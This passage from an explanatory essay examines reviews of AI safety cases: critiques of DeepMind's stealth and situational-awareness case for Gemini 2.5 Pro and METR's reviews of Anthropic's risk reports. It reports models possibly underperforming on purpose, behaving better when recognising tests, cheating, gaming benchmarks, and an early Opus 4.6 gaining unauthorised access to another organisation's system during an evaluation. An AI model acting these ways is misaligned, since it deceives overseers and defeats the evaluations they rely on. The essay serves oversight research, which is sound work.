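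The reviewers praised the clear main claim, the thoughtful evaluations and DeepMind's decision to publish them. They also found DeepMind unusually open about the case's dependence on tests and some of its defeaters.

Several of the reviewers' objections were unrelated to test scores. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case also depended on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which DeepMind was working to improve. Situational awareness, for example, makes a product more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to specify what behaviour would make the case invalid.

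The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary checks without anyone having to hide it.

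The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Only CrowdStrike is a counterexample by that definition, because Knight Capital lost less than $1 billion. DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as significant harm to humanity, and might not count CrowdStrike either. The disagreement can't be settled without a definition, which is a good reason to ask for one before running any tests.

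It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. The reviewers judged it as support for a deployment decision. That standard is harsh for a research paper, especially when they criticise it for not including a full hazard analysis, but it is fair for the evidence because Phuong and colleagues drew a conclusion about real deployment.

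### Support for narrow and broad claims

Two of the reviewers examined how strongly the test results supported DeepMind's claims. They applied the reasoning behind the likelihood ratio and divided the question into three parts: whether the tests are a reasonable stand-in for the ability (*proxy validity*), whether the results robustly show that the model did badly on them (*benchmark performance*), and how far those results support a claim about deployment (*transfer*).

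| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the top human-level stealth that matters in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviours that the tests measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that matters in deployment | Weak |

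The reviewers thought the tests of situational awareness were narrow and the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. In use, the model might also have tools and accumulated information that it lacked in the tests. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose. No test can prove this, but DeepMind could reduce the doubt by training the model to do its best on similar tasks and then testing it again.

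The reviewers withheld numerical scores because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about validity and transfer, which more precise arithmetic would not settle. The two who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the outputs directly useful. This is understandable, since "moderate for the tasks, weak for deployment" would describe most tests of language models. The specific objections are more helpful to a developer who wants to improve the case.

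Barrett had also led an earlier project that tried to calculate confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* concerns the claim that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two further claims support it: that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. The researchers calculated confidence for a fragment of the argument with seven components. To reach 95 per cent overall, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each component:

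0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

Adding up the seven doubts of 0.7 per cent gives almost the same result, 4.9 per cent. The researchers estimated such probabilities by having language models play a panel of experts. Other people can repeat this procedure, unlike a private judgement, but a panel of similar models may make the same mistake every time.

Their advice on which doubts to investigate first is easier to use. They consider how much a doubt could reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. For the sandbox, name lookups should come near the top, partly because the engineer can test for them in minutes.

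### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. In the first review, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because of the models' limited abilities.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's *misaligned* actions (those that conflict with what its developer intends) was very low but not negligible. Of the 15 claims it rated, including this conclusion, METR agreed with nine, mostly agreed with five and was uncertain about one. It found significant problems in the reasoning for eight of the 15, but none that changed the main conclusion.

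METR agreed that Anthropic's assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6. But it was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR therefore accepted that the model had passed, but did not accept premise 3, that a dangerous model would have failed.

METR had two major disagreements with Anthropic. The alignment tests relied on artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth whether evaluation awareness affected the results. In other tests, the model had behaved in clearly misaligned ways, such as cheating. METR also found little evidence of a limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which METR did not expect to detect dangerous new abilities reliably.

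Anthropic told METR privately that its own experiments on hidden side tasks had methodological faults, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at such tasks than reported. This made METR slightly less concerned about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect that other experiments had faults nobody had noticed.

METR's confidence in its conclusion also depended partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Such a record can miss incidents that nobody notices. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic found the incident only in or after August. It happened in testing, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use.

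This incident was one of four such incidents in environments built by the same evaluation partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environments to the open internet. The sandbox engineer's ten connection attempts could have exposed this mistake within seconds, because one successful connection would have been enough.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It learned only while gathering material for METR that the search had missed some transcripts. It then searched about 481 million and found the four incidents known by then, but no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents again is a positive control, but a small one. A search with an independent 47 per cent chance of catching each such incident would still find all four about 5 per cent of the time. The four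 incidents came from one partner's environments and probably resemble each other, which makes the check weaker still.

### Agreement about the risk and doubts about the evidence

Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from very low in February 2026 to low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR examined the new rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

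The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Someone can accept the rating and still reject much of the argument for it, just as an assessor can believe that a sandbox is closed because it has no network device, while giving no weight to ten refused connection attempts. But agreement for this reason may not last, because its main support would not hold for a more capable model.

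The review was relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced greater access for independent evaluators.

Anthropic had already acknowledged some of these doubts in the limitations section of its *Risk Report* (2026). It warned that models might have stronger covert abilities than it believed, that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness might be more common than it thought. Anthropic still judged it "very unlikely" that it had missed severe, pervasive misalignment. Anthropic and METR therefore disagree less about which doubts exist than about how much confidence the evidence can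 support despite them.

METR has been more critical of Anthropic's claims about AI that automates research and development. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its finding that catastrophic risk from such automation was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that most of the autonomy tests were saturated, so the finding about the model's abilities depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Surveying more staff would reduce chance variation, but they could all share the same mistaken impression of the model.

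By November METR had much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public can check little of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where they have to trust the reviewer.

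### Whether the person deciding understands the case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that we can no longer safely assume the writers of a good safety case understood the system. It used to be hard to write one without that understanding, but developers work under time pressure, and AI can now generate documents that look coherent even if nobody understands them. AI is also already involved in reviewing, as in Anthropic's August report, which includes a review by Claude of the company's misalignment assessment.

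They propose that developers first write an *Understanding Basis*. It should show that the safety argument is logically sound and supported by evidence, and that its simplifications are accurate enough for the decision. It should also compare the argument with outside sources and explain any disagreement.

The person who approves the system then writes a *Personal Understanding Statement*, a small assurance case for the claim that they understand enough to decide. It covers the decision, how it is framed, the system in its setting, and the safety argument. For each subject, they must show they can explain it, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise their view. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

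An auditor could ask the manager what the sandbox test script would report if the outside server were switched off. The correct answer is ten errors and a pass. A manager who expects the test to fail has misunderstood the evidence, even if the written case explains it well.

The researchers tried the method on an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. The company is deciding whether to let an AI coding agent write software for its products, and uses DeepMind's scheming case as part of its own safety argument. Playing the roles led the researchers to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They also found that companies like RobotCorp would benefit from developers' safety cases for the underlying models, which developers don't currently provide.

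They devised tests of whether a decision-maker understands the safety case, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether someone who didn't understand the case would fail.

### Which doubts more testing could remove

The reviewers didn't sort their objections by the five premises, and some fit more than one. Premise 3, that the test would probably have failed if the control did not hold, was the most persistent problem. It was in doubt when DeepMind couldn't exclude deliberate underperformance, when METR was unsure whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals, and in METR's October review. Premise 5 was nearly as much of a problem, mostly because the reviewers of DeepMind's case saw only a weak connection between the tests and real use.

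| Doubt | Premise | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini may have underperformed on purpose | 3 | Testing it again after training it to do its best |
| Opus 4.6 may have behaved better because it recognised the tests | 3 | Experiments that change its awareness and compare its behaviour |
| DeepMind's stealth tests may be too similar | 4 | New tests of different kinds |
| Gemini may have tools in use that it lacked in the tests | 5 | A description of the deployed system, then tests of that system |
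| Severe harm may not require exceptional stealth | 2 | Analysis of accidents and other ways to cause harm |
| "Severe harm" has no agreed meaning in the case | 2 | A decision by DeepMind |

Four of these doubts require new or different tests, and the last two require analysis or a decision. Running the existing tests more often would not resolve any of them.

Premise 5 can also fail because of how a company runs its own system. The Next Web reports that Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models helping anyone build biological weapons, but that until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through the company's platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Tests of the filters on the public product could have passed every day during those eleven months. Listing every place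 where people used the models and checking the filters in each would have been more useful than writing harder test questions.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to game them. If so, more questions of the same kind would add little, and a developer needs tests that training could not have influenced.

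Barrett, Bloomfield and their fellow reviewers of DeepMind's case go further, arguing that tests of behaviour alone can't give enough assurance for a highly critical deployment if nobody can examine how the model works inside. They also want evidence about the developer's processes and organisation, as aviation and nuclear regulators do. Such evidence can show whether the people responsible for a model would notice a problem and act on it, though not what the model will do.

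Better tests can also undermine a safety case. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fit the trend from earlier models. To find a limit by testing alone, METR would need more hard tasks. If a model solved those too, its developer could no longer argue that the model lacked the ability, and would have to rely on safeguards and alignment training, where METR found Anthropic's case weaker.
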